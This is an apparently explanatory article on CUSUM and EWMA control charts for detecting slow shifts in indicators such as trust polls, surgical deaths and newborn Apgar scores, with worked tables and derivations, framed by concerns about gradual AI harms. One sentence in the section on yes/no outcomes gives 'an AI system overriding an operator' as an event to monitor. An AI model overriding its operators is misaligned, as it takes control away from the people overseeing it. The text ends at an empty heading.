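# CUSUM and EWMA charts for detecting slow change in societal indicators

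## Why a slow change can stay below a fixed threshold

CUSUM (cumulative sum) and EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) charts are statistical tools for detecting a small, lasting change in the average of a repeated measurement. Statisticians developed both in the 1950s for factories, where a machine can slip slightly out of adjustment and keep making parts that each look normal. Similarly, a harm in a society can grow a little every year without any single year's figure looking bad enough to act on.

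Much of the recent worry about gradual harms concerns artificial intelligence. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a catastrophe caused by one decisive event with one that builds up from smaller harms until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar concern that people could lose control through incremental AI development. Human skills may also decline gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. It also warns that AI-generated material may degrade the information people rely on. Public trust could plausibly erode as well.

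It is unclear how much of this will happen. The report calls the idea that such effects could add up across a whole society "highly speculative" and says that methods for detecting or measuring the combined effect are lacking. Few researchers seem to be studying the problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of roughly 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them about deskilling. They suggest this is partly because such threats are less tangible than, say, violent content, and harder to identify early. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, attribute part of the difficulty to measurement, which requires choosing an outcome, a duration, a baseline and a size of change that matters. It is also hard to identify the cause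 of a change, since many other things change in people's lives while they use AI. A control chart can help with the measurement but can't establish the cause.

### Noise, baseline and shift

Suppose a polling firm asks 600 different people every month whether they trust the government. The share who say yes is an indicator, a number measured repeatedly to stand for something of interest. Even if nobody's opinion changed, the share would vary from month to month because each sample contains different people. This variation is called noise, and its usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a reading and the average. When readings follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

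If 40% of the public trusts the government, the results of repeated polls of 600 people will have a standard deviation of two percentage points around an average of 40%. That average and standard deviation are the baseline, which describes how the readings should behave when nothing has changed. The indicator is "in control" as long as its readings vary only as the baseline predicts. The term doesn't imply that the level is good, so a country where trust held steady at 15% would also be in control.

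A shift, written δ, is a change in the average, measured in standard deviations of a single reading. If trust falls from 40% to 39%, δ is 0.5. The fall can be a step, which happens all at once and lasts, or a drift, which grows with each reading. Either way, a one-point fall means about 1% of adults have changed their minds, which is a lot of people, but it is only half the size of the ordinary monthly noise.

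### Shewhart's chart

The standard way to monitor such a number is with a control chart. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the modern version in a memorandum of 16 May 1924 and published a book on the method in 1931, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency. The chart shows readings in time order around a centre line at the baseline average, with control limits usually set three standard deviations above and below it. For the poll, those limits are 46% and 34%. A reading outside them is a signal to look for a cause.

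Setting control limits at three standard deviations is a convention. Limits at that distance give a false signal in about three of every thousand readings, and NIST describes the similar industry standard of two in a thousand as "a purely arbitrary number". A factory can set wider limits if searching for the cause of a false signal is expensive.

The chart compares each reading with the limits separately, so it can miss a slow change. Boning (2008), in *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, a lecture course at MIT, describes the chart as a running hypothesis test in which the engineer asks afresh with every new sample whether the process has shifted. Suppose the monthly poll stays below its average of 40 for a whole year, with readings such as 38, 39, 37, 39 and 38. Chance alone would produce twelve readings in a row below the average about once in 4,000 tries, but a chart with only the three-standard-deviation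 rule would give no signal because no single reading crosses a limit.

### From 370 readings to 155

Statisticians measure how slow such a rule is by its run length, the number of readings until it signals. The average run length, or ARL, is the mean of that number. ARL0 is the ARL when nothing has changed, so every signal is a false alarm. ARL1 is the ARL after a change, and a lower value means faster detection.

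For Shewhart's chart, both are calculated the same way. If each reading independently has a chance *p* of falling outside the limits, the average wait for one that does is 1/*p* readings, just as the average wait for a six is six throws of a die.

When an indicator is not changing, a normally distributed reading falls more than three standard deviations above its average with probability 0.00135, and more than three below with the same probability. The combined probability is 0.0027, which means one false alarm about every 370 readings on average. With monthly polls, that is about one every 31 years, which most offices could tolerate.

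If trust falls to 39% and stays there, the readings scatter around the new average, but the limits remain at 34 and 46. The lower limit is now five points away, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the upper limit is seven points away, or 3.5. The probabilities of a reading beyond each limit are 0.0062 and 0.0002, which add up to 0.0064. On average, it therefore takes about 155 readings to get one outside the limits, which is 13 years for a monthly indicator and 39 years for a quarterly one.

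The run lengths below are NIST's, rounded. The chances are their inverses.

| Shift (δ) | Chance of a signal at each reading | Average run length | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 370 | 31 years | 93 years |
| 0.25 | 0.36% | 281 | 23 years | 70 years |
| 0.5 | 0.64% | 155 | 13 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 2.3% | 44 | 3.7 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 16% | 6.3 | 6 months | 19 months |
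| 3 | 50% | 2 | 2 months | 6 months |

The chart is therefore quick to detect large changes, which hardly need a chart. If trust fell six points overnight, the chart would signal after two polls on average, and journalists would probably have noticed the fall anyway. But a shift of 0.25 in the table's units barely changes the chance of a signal.

A small δ can still matter in practice. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a tutorial from a statistics software company, describes a car engine thermostat meant to stay between 90 and 110 °C. If its average rises from about 104 to 110, the top of the design range, about half the readings would be too hot. Because single readings have a standard deviation of nearly 10 degrees, δ is only about 0.6, and a Shewhart chart would take more than a hundred readings on average to signal the shift.

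The waits also vary widely around their average. In *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010) report that the standard deviation of the run length is nearly equal to its mean. For a shift of 0.4, the mean is 200.10 readings and the standard deviation is 199.58. In the polling example, one wait in twenty would end within eight months of the fall in trust, and another one in twenty would last more than 38 years.

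All of this describes a step change, which is easier to detect because the whole shift is present from the first reading. If trust instead fell by a fifth of a point a year, it would take five years to lose that one point, and until then the chance of a signal at each poll would be lower than the 0.64% in the table.

The figures also assume a normal distribution and an exactly known baseline. Counts of rare events violate the first assumption badly. In a NIST example where the count averages 0.8 per period, the chance of a false signal above the upper limit is 0.009, or about one in 111 readings.

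### Why lower limits don't help much

Moving the limits closer together shortens the wait for a signal but causes more false alarms. With limits at two standard deviations, which for the poll means 36% and 44%, a signal comes about every 14 readings after the fall to 39%, instead of every 155. When nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about every 22 readings.

With limits at two standard deviations, an office would investigate five or six alarms over ten years of monthly polls if trust had never moved, and about nine if trust had dropped a point at the start. That difference is too small to tell the two decades apart confidently by counting alarms. Lowering the limits from three standard deviations to two also makes each alarm weaker evidence of a change, because signals come only 1.6 times as often after the shift as before it, rather than 2.4 times as often.

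The chart also does not show which alarms are false. When a student raised this objection in the lecture, Boning agreed that a point outside the limits is not enough to tell. The engineer has to check the measurement, then look back over the earlier points, where a slow drift may be visible in hindsight. If that doesn't settle it, the engineer has to question the operators and examine the equipment. Boning says many factories instead ignore the first alarm and investigate only if the next reading is also outside the limits. This works very well against false alarms but is hopeless for detecting slow change. With three-standard-deviation limits and a shift of half a standard deviation, two signals in a row would take about 24,000 readings on average, or two thousand years of monthly polls.

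Better measurement helps where someone can pay for it. Polling 2,400 people a month instead of 600 would cut the sampling noise from two points to one. The same one-point fall would then equal one standard deviation, and the average wait for a signal would drop from 155 months to 44. But nobody can enlarge the past samples of an existing series, and some of the noise in a social indicator does not depend on sample size.

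### Pooling evidence across readings

In the year of polls that all came in below 40, no single reading is remarkable, but together they are. A better rule considers the readings together, so it can use information that a threshold rule discards. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this discarding "information loss" in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

Factory engineers recognised this problem early and added rules about runs of readings. Under the best-known set, from the Western Electric Company, the chart also signals when two of the last three readings lie more than two standard deviations from the centre line on the same side, when four of the last five lie more than one standard deviation away on the same side, or when eight in a row fall on one side. These rules make the chart more sensitive to small shifts, but part of the gain comes from signalling more often overall. NIST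 puts the false alarm rate at about one in 92 readings, four times the rate without the added rules.

To compare rules fairly, Antzoulakos and Rakitzis set them all to the same false alarm rate (ARL0 = 370.4) and calculated how long each took to signal after a shift. One rule, which looks at no more than five readings at a time, signals when four readings lie beyond 0.949 standard deviations on the same side, with at most one milder reading on that side among them. It takes about 102 readings on average to signal a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 200 for the plain Shewhart chart, and 48 compared with 120 for a shift of 0.6.

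Using more past readings detects a small shift even sooner. If the monthly polls are averaged by calendar year, the standard deviation falls from 2 points to about 0.58, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. With limits at 38.8% and 41.2%, the yearly chart gives a false alarm once in 31 years when nothing has changed, the same rate as the monthly chart. After trust falls to 39%, each yearly average has about a one-in-three chance of landing outside the limits, so the average wait for a signal is about 35 months. With the same respondents, the average wait on the monthly chart was 155 months.

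Pooling by calendar year is clumsy. The figure of 35 months holds only if the fall happened on 1 January. If it happened in July, that year's average would include six months of readings from before the fall, which would hide part of it. Even a sudden collapse in February would go unreported until December. Twelve months is also an arbitrary choice, because the smaller the shift, the longer the block needed to detect it. A monitoring office would want a running record that takes in each new reading as it arrives and retains some information from earlier ones. CUSUM and EWMA charts both do this. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading. The change isn't visible in a plot of the raw data, but a CUSUM of the same data signalled 60 readings after it. This was a single simulated run, so the result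 could be due to luck.

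## How a CUSUM chart works

Ewan Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published the CUSUM chart in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. The chart plots a running total of how far each reading lies from the baseline. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for the method, compares this to a golf score. Golfers subtract par from their strokes at each hole and add up the differences, so a player who is one over par at most holes ends the round well over par, even if no single hole went badly.

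The standard applies this to the voltages of 40 small motors with a target of 10 volts. All 40 readings lie inside the limits of a Shewhart chart, but the running total of their deviations rises to +23 by the 15th motor, falls to −11 by the 32nd and rises to +11 by the last. The slope of the total over any stretch is the average deviation from the target. Motors 16 to 32 averaged 8 volts, and the last eight averaged nearly 13.

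A plain running total is useful for looking back over old data, but it works poorly as an alarm. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), points out that the total's variance grows with every reading, even when nothing has changed. After 100 in-control readings, the total is typically about ten times the standard deviation of a single reading away from zero, so it would eventually cross any fixed limit by chance. Page's chart keeps the variance from growing indefinitely by subtracting a small allowance at each reading and never letting the total go below zero.

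### The rule

The first step is to standardise each reading by subtracting the baseline average and dividing by the baseline standard deviation. The result, z, is the reading's distance from the average in standard deviations. For a rise, the CUSUM after reading number i is then

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k), starting from C₀ = 0,

and the chart signals when C passes the decision limit h. To catch a fall, the office runs a second total with the sign of z reversed:

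Dᵢ = max(0, Dᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ − k).

An office that cares about both directions runs both totals side by side.

The allowance k is usually half the shift the office wants to catch. While the indicator is in control, z averages zero, so the sum falls by k per reading on average, and the restart keeps it near zero. After a shift of size δ, z averages δ and the sum rises by δ − k per reading on average. If k is half of δ, this average rise equals the average fall before the shift.

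A shift smaller than k won't push the total upward. In the trust poll, where single readings have a standard deviation of two points, k = 0.5 suits a shift of two points. A one-point shift would only cancel the allowance, so an office that wanted to catch it should use k = 0.25. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0 is the same as one side of a Shewhart chart, so the Shewhart chart is the right tool for shifts of six standard deviations.

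The decision limit h sets how much evidence the office requires before it acts. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection, as widening the limits does on a Shewhart chart.

### Fourteen readings

Suppose the polling firm reports the share of people who do *not* trust the government. The baseline average is then 60% and the noise is the same as before, so a Shewhart chart would have its limits at 54% and 66%. In the invented series below, the average rises after the sixth poll, and the CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

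| Reading | Distrust | z | z − k | Total without restart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.4% | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 61.0% | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 59.6% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 61.8% | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 58.8% | −0.6 | −1.1 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 62.8% | 1.4 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 61.2% | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 1.0 |
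| 9 | 63.8% | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 60.4% | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 63.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 62.2% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 61.4% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 63.6% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | **5.2** |

The CUSUM signals at reading 14, although no reading is as much as two standard deviations from the average. Reading 10 is close to the baseline and lowers the total only slightly, so the total still reflects the evidence from the three months before it.

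The Western Electric rule about eight readings in a row on one side of the centre line would also have signalled at reading 14. But according to an approximation in Bourazas's slides, a pair of CUSUMs with these settings gives a false alarm only about once every 470 readings, roughly a fifth as often as the full set of Western Electric rules.

Without the restart, the total would have been only 2.3 at reading 14, because the quiet months at the start would have pushed it down to −2.9. After 100 quiet months it would be around −50, and a shift of one standard deviation would then need about 110 more readings to bring it up to 5. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this problem building up credit. They simulated it for surgery, comparing a CUSUM with a popular hospital chart that plots expected minus observed deaths and has no restart. In one scenario, patients died at the expected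 rate of about 10%, except that patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, all 10,000 simulated CUSUMs were over their limits, compared with 32% of the other charts. Part of the difference arises because the other chart's limits widen over time.

*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) gives an equivalent definition that makes the restart easier to understand. The CUSUM is the total without restart minus the lowest value that total has reached so far, including its starting value of zero. In the table, the total without restart is 2.3 and its lowest value is −2.9, so the CUSUM is 2.3 − (−2.9) = 5.2.

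### Where the formula comes from

Page arrived at the chart heuristically, according to Xie and colleagues, but it can also be derived from the likelihood ratio, a standard way to weigh evidence between two hypotheses. Under the hypothesis "unchanged", a reading x comes from a distribution f₀, and under "changed" it comes from a distribution f₁. The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is how many times more probable x is under "changed" than under "unchanged". For independent readings, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Each reading therefore contributes a score of log f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is positive if "changed" explains the reading better and negative if "unchanged" does.

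For normal readings the score is simple. If z has average 0 before the change and δ after it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the squared terms cancel:

log f₁(z)/f₀(z) = −(z − δ)²/2 + z²/2 = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

This is z − k, with k = δ/2, multiplied by a constant factor δ that only changes the scale of h. The allowance k is halfway between the old average and the new one, where a reading is equally likely under both hypotheses. With δ = 1, reading 7 in the table (z = 1.4) scores 0.9, so it is about 2.5 times as probable after the shift as before it. Reading 10 (z = 0.2) scores −0.3, which is mild evidence against a change.

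If the office knew that any change began with reading 7, it could add up the scores from that reading onwards. It doesn't know the start date, so it has to consider every possible one. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the CUSUM by calculating the sum for each date and taking the largest. At reading 14, the largest of the fourteen sums is 5.2, for a change that began with reading 7. The sum is 2.3 for a start at reading 1, 4.5 for reading 5 and 4.2 for reading 9.

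There is no need to recalculate all these sums each month. A new reading adds the same score to every candidate date, so the date with the largest sum still has the largest sum. The only new possibility is that the change hasn't happened yet and will begin with the next reading. This possibility has a score of zero because there is no evidence for it so far. Page's formula therefore sets the new maximum to the old maximum plus the new score, or to zero if that is greater. The sum restarts at zero when "no change yet" fits the readings better than a change at any past date.

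From the same derivation, a CUSUM of 5.2 with δ = 1 means that readings 7 to 14 are about 180 times (e to the power 5.2) more probable if the average rose by one standard deviation after reading 6 than if it never moved. This doesn't make the odds of a real change 180 to 1, because the start date is the most favourable of all the candidates and the office checked the total every month, so a run like this had many opportunities to arise by chance. The odds also depend on how common such changes are.

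Another limitation is that the formula needs a specific "changed" distribution, so in practice the office has to guess how large the shift will be. *Sequential change-point detection* mentions adaptive versions that estimate the new distribution as the readings come in.

### Wald's sequential test

Before Page developed his chart, Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) described the sequential probability ratio test, which also adds up log-likelihood ratios. The test chooses between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. The tester stops when the total reaches either an upper boundary, accepting "changed", or a lower one, accepting "unchanged". Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

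Wald's test suits an inspector who has to accept or reject a batch of goods, but not an office that has to monitor trust indefinitely. If the office had applied it to the fourteen polls with boundaries at −2 and 5, the total without restart would have been −2.2 after reading 4. The office would have correctly accepted "unchanged" and stopped polling three months before the first reading after the shift.

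Page's method begins a new test whenever the previous one ends in "unchanged". Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, describes a CUSUM as a series of Wald tests, each with its lower boundary at zero and its upper boundary at h. The table contains six of these tests. The first four last one reading each, the fifth covers readings 5 and 6, and all five end in "unchanged". The sixth begins at reading 7 and ends in a signal.

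Treating the chart as a series of tests also helps with calculating run lengths. Each test starts from zero, so the average run length is the average length of one test divided by the chance that a test ends in a signal. When nothing has changed, the tests are short but almost none end in a signal, so false alarms are far apart.

### The version for yes/no outcomes

Many indicators consist of separate events that either happen or don't, such as a patient dying or an AI system overriding an operator. The CUSUM can then take in each case as it occurs, without waiting for a monthly average. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, give the two scores that replace z − k. If p₀ is the baseline failure rate and p₁ is the rate that the office wants to catch, they are

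- log(p₁/p₀) for a failure, and
- log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a success.

The scores for a failed and a successful operation are both log-likelihood ratios. When the chart is designed to detect a rise in failures, a failure has a positive score and a success has a negative one. The paper also adjusts the scores for each patient's risk before the operation.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied the method to births at a hospital in Bristol. They tracked low Apgar scores, meaning scores below 7 out of 10 on a quick check of a newborn's condition five minutes after birth. Among women having their first baby, the baseline rate was 0.60%, and the chart was designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds, to about 0.89%. With these rates, each low score adds about 0.40 to the total and every other birth subtracts about 0.003, so it takes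 about 134 other births to cancel one low score. The total tends to fall at the baseline rate, when a low score comes once in 167 births, and to rise at the higher rate, when one comes about every 111 births.

The researchers set the limit at 1, so three low scores within about 70 births are enough for a signal. When they ran the 2005 records through the chart in order, it signalled at the 755th and 1,387th births. The rates in the periods before those signals were 0.93% and 0.95%, well above the baseline. But in their simulations this chart gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average, and the hospital had almost 2,000 such births that year, so one of the two signals could easily have been chance. The researchers chose a low limit because, with such a rare outcome, a higher one might have missed a return to the hospital's old, worse rate.

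The chart works in much the same way for monthly counts. The office adds each count to the running total and subtracts an allowance that lies between the old average and the new one. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, Bourazas gives the allowance as the difference between the two averages divided by the difference between their logarithms. If incidents average four a month and the office wants to detect a rise to six, the allowance is about 4.9.

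### Dating the change

When a CUSUM signals, it also estimates when the change happened. The total in the table was last at zero at reading 6, so the estimated change lies between readings 6 and 7. Emura and Ho (2016) trace this method to Page's original paper. It is consistent with the derivation above, because the last zero marks the start date with the highest likelihood if the shift has the size the chart is tuned to.

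The date is only an estimate. It will be too early if the total was already above zero when the change came, and too late if a few low readings send the total back to zero afterwards. If reading 8 had been −1.0 instead of 0.6, the estimated date would have been two months later and the chart wouldn't have signalled by reading 14. Wu (2004), in *Bias of estimator of change point detected by a CUSUM procedure*, derived a formula for the average error when the change comes long after monitoring began and the limit is high.

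Pignatiello and Samuel recommend using the chart only for the signal and then dating the change separately by maximum likelihood, which tries every start date and estimates the size of the shift from the data as well. They also show how to calculate a range of plausible dates. For the fourteen polls, maximum likelihood gives the same date as the last zero. For a societal indicator, I expect the range to be more useful than the single date because it limits which events could have caused the change.

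### Starting the chart above zero

A CUSUM that starts at zero is slow to react if the indicator has already shifted when monitoring begins. Lucas and Crosier therefore proposed a head start, in which the total starts between zero and h, often halfway. If the polling office had begun monitoring at reading 7 with a total of 2.5, the chart would have signalled at the fifth poll instead of the eighth.

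A head start does little harm if nothing is wrong. If the chart had begun reading 1 with a total of 2.5, the allowance and the ordinary readings would have brought the total back to zero by reading 6, and the rest of the table would be the same. A head start is also useful after an alarm, when the office has tried to fix a problem and wants to know quickly if the fix failed.

### What a signal leaves open

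A signal means that the readings have drifted further from the baseline than the office was willing to attribute to chance. It may still be a false alarm because, as Steiner and colleagues note, a CUSUM will eventually signal even if nothing ever changes.

A CUSUM chart can also signal when the spread of the readings changes but their average does not. In an example from Bourazas, a chart that gives a false alarm every 200 readings signals after about 15 when the standard deviation of the readings doubles and their average stays the same. A polling firm could double the standard deviation of its results by cutting its sample from 600 people to 150. Sibanda and Sibanda recommend checking the accuracy of the data before investigating anything else. This seems right for polls too, because a new question wording or survey method can look like a change in opinion.

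Even if the change is real, the chart can't identify its cause. In surgery, Steiner and colleagues want an independent assessor to review the deaths that led to the signal. The surgeon may be at fault, or the patients may have been sicker than recorded, or the care after the operation may have been poor. After the investigation, the hospital would usually reset the total to zero and continue monitoring.

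A signal also doesn't mean that the change is large enough to matter. The chart measures shifts relative to the noise, which depends on the sample size. If the firm polled 60,000 people a month, the standard deviation would be 0.2 points, and the same chart would react to a rise in distrust from 60% to 60.2% as readily as it now reacts to a rise to 62%. The office can estimate the size of the change by averaging the readings since the chart was last at zero, which gives 2.3 points for the fourteen polls. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because a chart is more likely to signal after chance has pushed several readings upward. Before choosing k, the office would do well to settle the political question of whether two extra points of distrust call for any action.

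## How an EWMA chart works

S. W. Roberts introduced the EWMA chart in 1959, five years after Page's CUSUM. The chart plots a smoothed version of the indicator and signals when the smoothed value moves too far from the baseline. An EWMA keeps every reading but gives it less weight as it ages, whereas a CUSUM drops everything before its last restart.

With z again standing for a reading's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, the average after reading number i is

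Eᵢ = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)Eᵢ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0.

The smoothing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the new average is one-fifth the newest reading and four-fifths the old average. The old average has the same make-up, so substituting it repeatedly gives

Eᵢ = λ[zᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁ + (1 − λ)²zᵢ₋₂ + …].

With λ = 0.2, the newest reading gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, then 12.8%, 10.2% and so on. The last three readings carry about half the total weight, and the last ten carry 89%. With λ = 0.05, the last 14 readings carry about half. With λ = 1, the average is just the newest reading, so the chart is the same as a Shewhart chart.

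### Setting the limits

The limits depend on how much the average varies when nothing has changed. If the readings are independent, the newest one tells nothing about the old average, so the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two parts add up. In the long run the average has the same variance V before and after each new reading. If σ is the standard deviation of a single reading, then

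V = λ²σ² + (1 − λ)²V, which gives V = σ²λ/(2 − λ).

The standard deviation of the average is therefore σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), and the chart's limits lie L times this value above and below the baseline. For λ = 0.2 the square root is exactly one-third, so the EWMA has the same standard deviation as a plain average of nine readings.

L is usually a little below the customary three because successive averages share most of their readings, which gives the chart fewer independent chances of a false alarm. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco, 2019) tabulates a limit of 0.953 for λ = 0.2 and one false alarm per 370 readings. Dividing by one-third gives L = 2.86. This falls between the values for neighbouring false alarm rates, which are 2.72 for one per 250 readings (Knoth, *Package 'spc'*, a software manual) and 2.96 for one per 500 (Lucas and Saccucci,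 1990, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*).

These limits are too wide at first, because the average starts at zero and its spread takes time to grow to its long-run value. With λ = 0.2, the spread is within 4% of that value after six readings. With λ = 0.05, it is still about a third below it, so the chart is slow to detect a change that was present from the start. One remedy is to start with narrower limits. Lucas and Saccucci instead give the EWMA a head start like the CUSUM's, using two averages, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. With λ = 0.05, this cuts the average wait to detect a shift of half a standard deviation from 28.8 readings to 19.5, but false alarms come every 434 readings on average instead of every 500.

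### The fourteen polls again

For the fourteen polls on distrust, the EWMA stays within 0.16 of zero up to reading 6. After that it climbs.

| Reading | Distrust | z | EWMA | EWMA as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.8% | −0.6 | 0.00 | 60.0% |
| 7 | 62.8% | 1.4 | 0.28 | 60.6% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 0.6 | 0.35 | 60.7% |
| 9 | 63.8% | 1.9 | 0.66 | 61.3% |
| 10 | 60.4% | 0.2 | 0.57 | 61.1% |
| 11 | 63.0% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 61.5% |
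| 12 | 62.2% | 1.1 | 0.82 | 61.6% |
| 13 | 61.4% | 0.7 | 0.80 | 61.6% |
| 14 | 63.6% | 1.8 | **1.00** | **62.0%** |

The last value is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 1.00, which is above the limit of 0.95 (61.9% distrust). The EWMA therefore signals at reading 14, as the CUSUM did. With L = 3, it would not have signalled at this reading, because the unrounded average of 0.998 is just below the limit of 1.000.

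Lucas and Saccucci ran a similar test on 19 simulated readings whose average rose by about one standard deviation after the tenth. Their EWMA chart signalled at reading 16, again the same reading as a CUSUM chart. A Shewhart chart with the same false alarm rate gave no signal.

### Choosing λ

With a small λ, the chart averages over more readings, so it detects smaller shifts but responds more slowly to large ones. Lucas and Saccucci calculated the average run lengths below for charts that all give one false alarm per 500 readings. They assumed the change was present from the first reading.

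| Shift (δ) | λ = 1 (Shewhart) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 255 | 150 | 106 | 84 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 89 | 42 | 31 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 55 | 18 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

They recommend fixing the false alarm rate first, then choosing the λ that soonest detects the shift that matters most, and finally checking how well the chart detects shifts of other sizes. At this false alarm rate, the best λ is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation and 0.36 for two. With λ = 0.05, the chart takes an average of 29 months to detect a one-point change (half a standard deviation) in the monthly trust poll, compared with 201 months for the Shewhart chart. The worked example uses λ = 0.2, a compromise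 that suits larger shifts.

Hunter suggested in 1986 instead choosing the λ that would have best predicted each next reading in the past data. Lucas and Saccucci object that the chart has to detect future shifts, and the past data may not contain similar ones. The objection seems decisive for an indicator that has been stable so far. Its best forecast is its baseline, so Hunter's method would push λ towards zero and leave the chart nearly unable to react.

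### EWMA or CUSUM?

To compare the two charts fairly, Lucas and Saccucci matched an EWMA with λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856 to a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both have a false alarm rate of one per 465 readings and are tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The table shows the average number of readings each takes to signal.

| Shift (δ) | EWMA, change at the start | CUSUM, change at the start | EWMA, later change | CUSUM, later change | EWMA, worst case |
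|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Lucas and Saccucci see little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA charts and suggest that an organisation already using one should stay with it. The EWMA detects the smallest shift four or five readings sooner, but this isn't a strong reason to prefer it, because an office worried about such shifts would use a CUSUM with a smaller allowance.

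An EWMA has an advantage on a public dashboard because it estimates the current level in the indicator's own units. At reading 14, an office could report that about 62% of people distrust the government and show the limit at 61.9%. A CUSUM of 5.2 would mean nothing to most readers. One EWMA also covers both rises and falls, whereas a CUSUM needs two totals. According to ISO's standard for EWMA charts, they are particularly worthwhile when readings come slowly, testing is expensive and a minor shift matters, as is true of many national surveys.

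The estimate lags behind the truth, however. The recursion can also be written as

Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ + λ(zᵢ − Eᵢ₋₁),

so with λ = 0.2 the average moves a fifth of the way towards each new reading. Eight readings after a step, it has on average covered 83% of the distance. With λ = 0.05 it has covered only 34%. The setting that best detects a small shift is therefore a poor guide to the present level, and a dashboard may need a second, faster average for display.

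The lag is worse if the average happens to be on the wrong side of the baseline when the change begins, a problem statisticians call inertia. Suppose the EWMA of the fourteen polls had fallen by chance to −0.9 by reading 6, just inside its lower limit. The same eight readings would then have raised it to only 0.85 by reading 14, so the chart would not have signalled. A CUSUM for rises would have been at zero at reading 6, however low the earlier readings were, and would have signalled as before.

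The last column of the table gives the average delay when the EWMA starts at or near the opposite limit. A shift of one standard deviation then takes 13.3 readings to detect instead of 9.8, and a shift of three takes 4.2 instead of 2.6. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) note in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* that the CUSUM's worst case is a total of zero, so its delays for a change at the start are also its worst. Lucas and Saccucci call the EWMA's worst case highly unlikely. But the average would be at least one of its own standard deviations below the baseline about one month in six, and an average that low would also have prevented the signal at reading 14.

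Inertia can even hide a large jump for a while. With λ = 0.2 and the average at its lower limit, a single poll could show distrust at 77%, up 17 points from the baseline, without triggering a signal. Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding Shewhart limits for single readings, set at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations to cause few extra false alarms. The chart would then also signal whenever a poll showed distrust above 68% or 69%, depending on the limit chosen.

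This addition is a bad idea if the data contain occasional wild values, because each would set off an alarm. For such data they propose ignoring a single reading more than four standard deviations from the baseline, and signalling if two such readings occur in a row. They don't recommend the rule for routine use, since wild values are themselves a sign of trouble with the data.

### The dispute over newer variants

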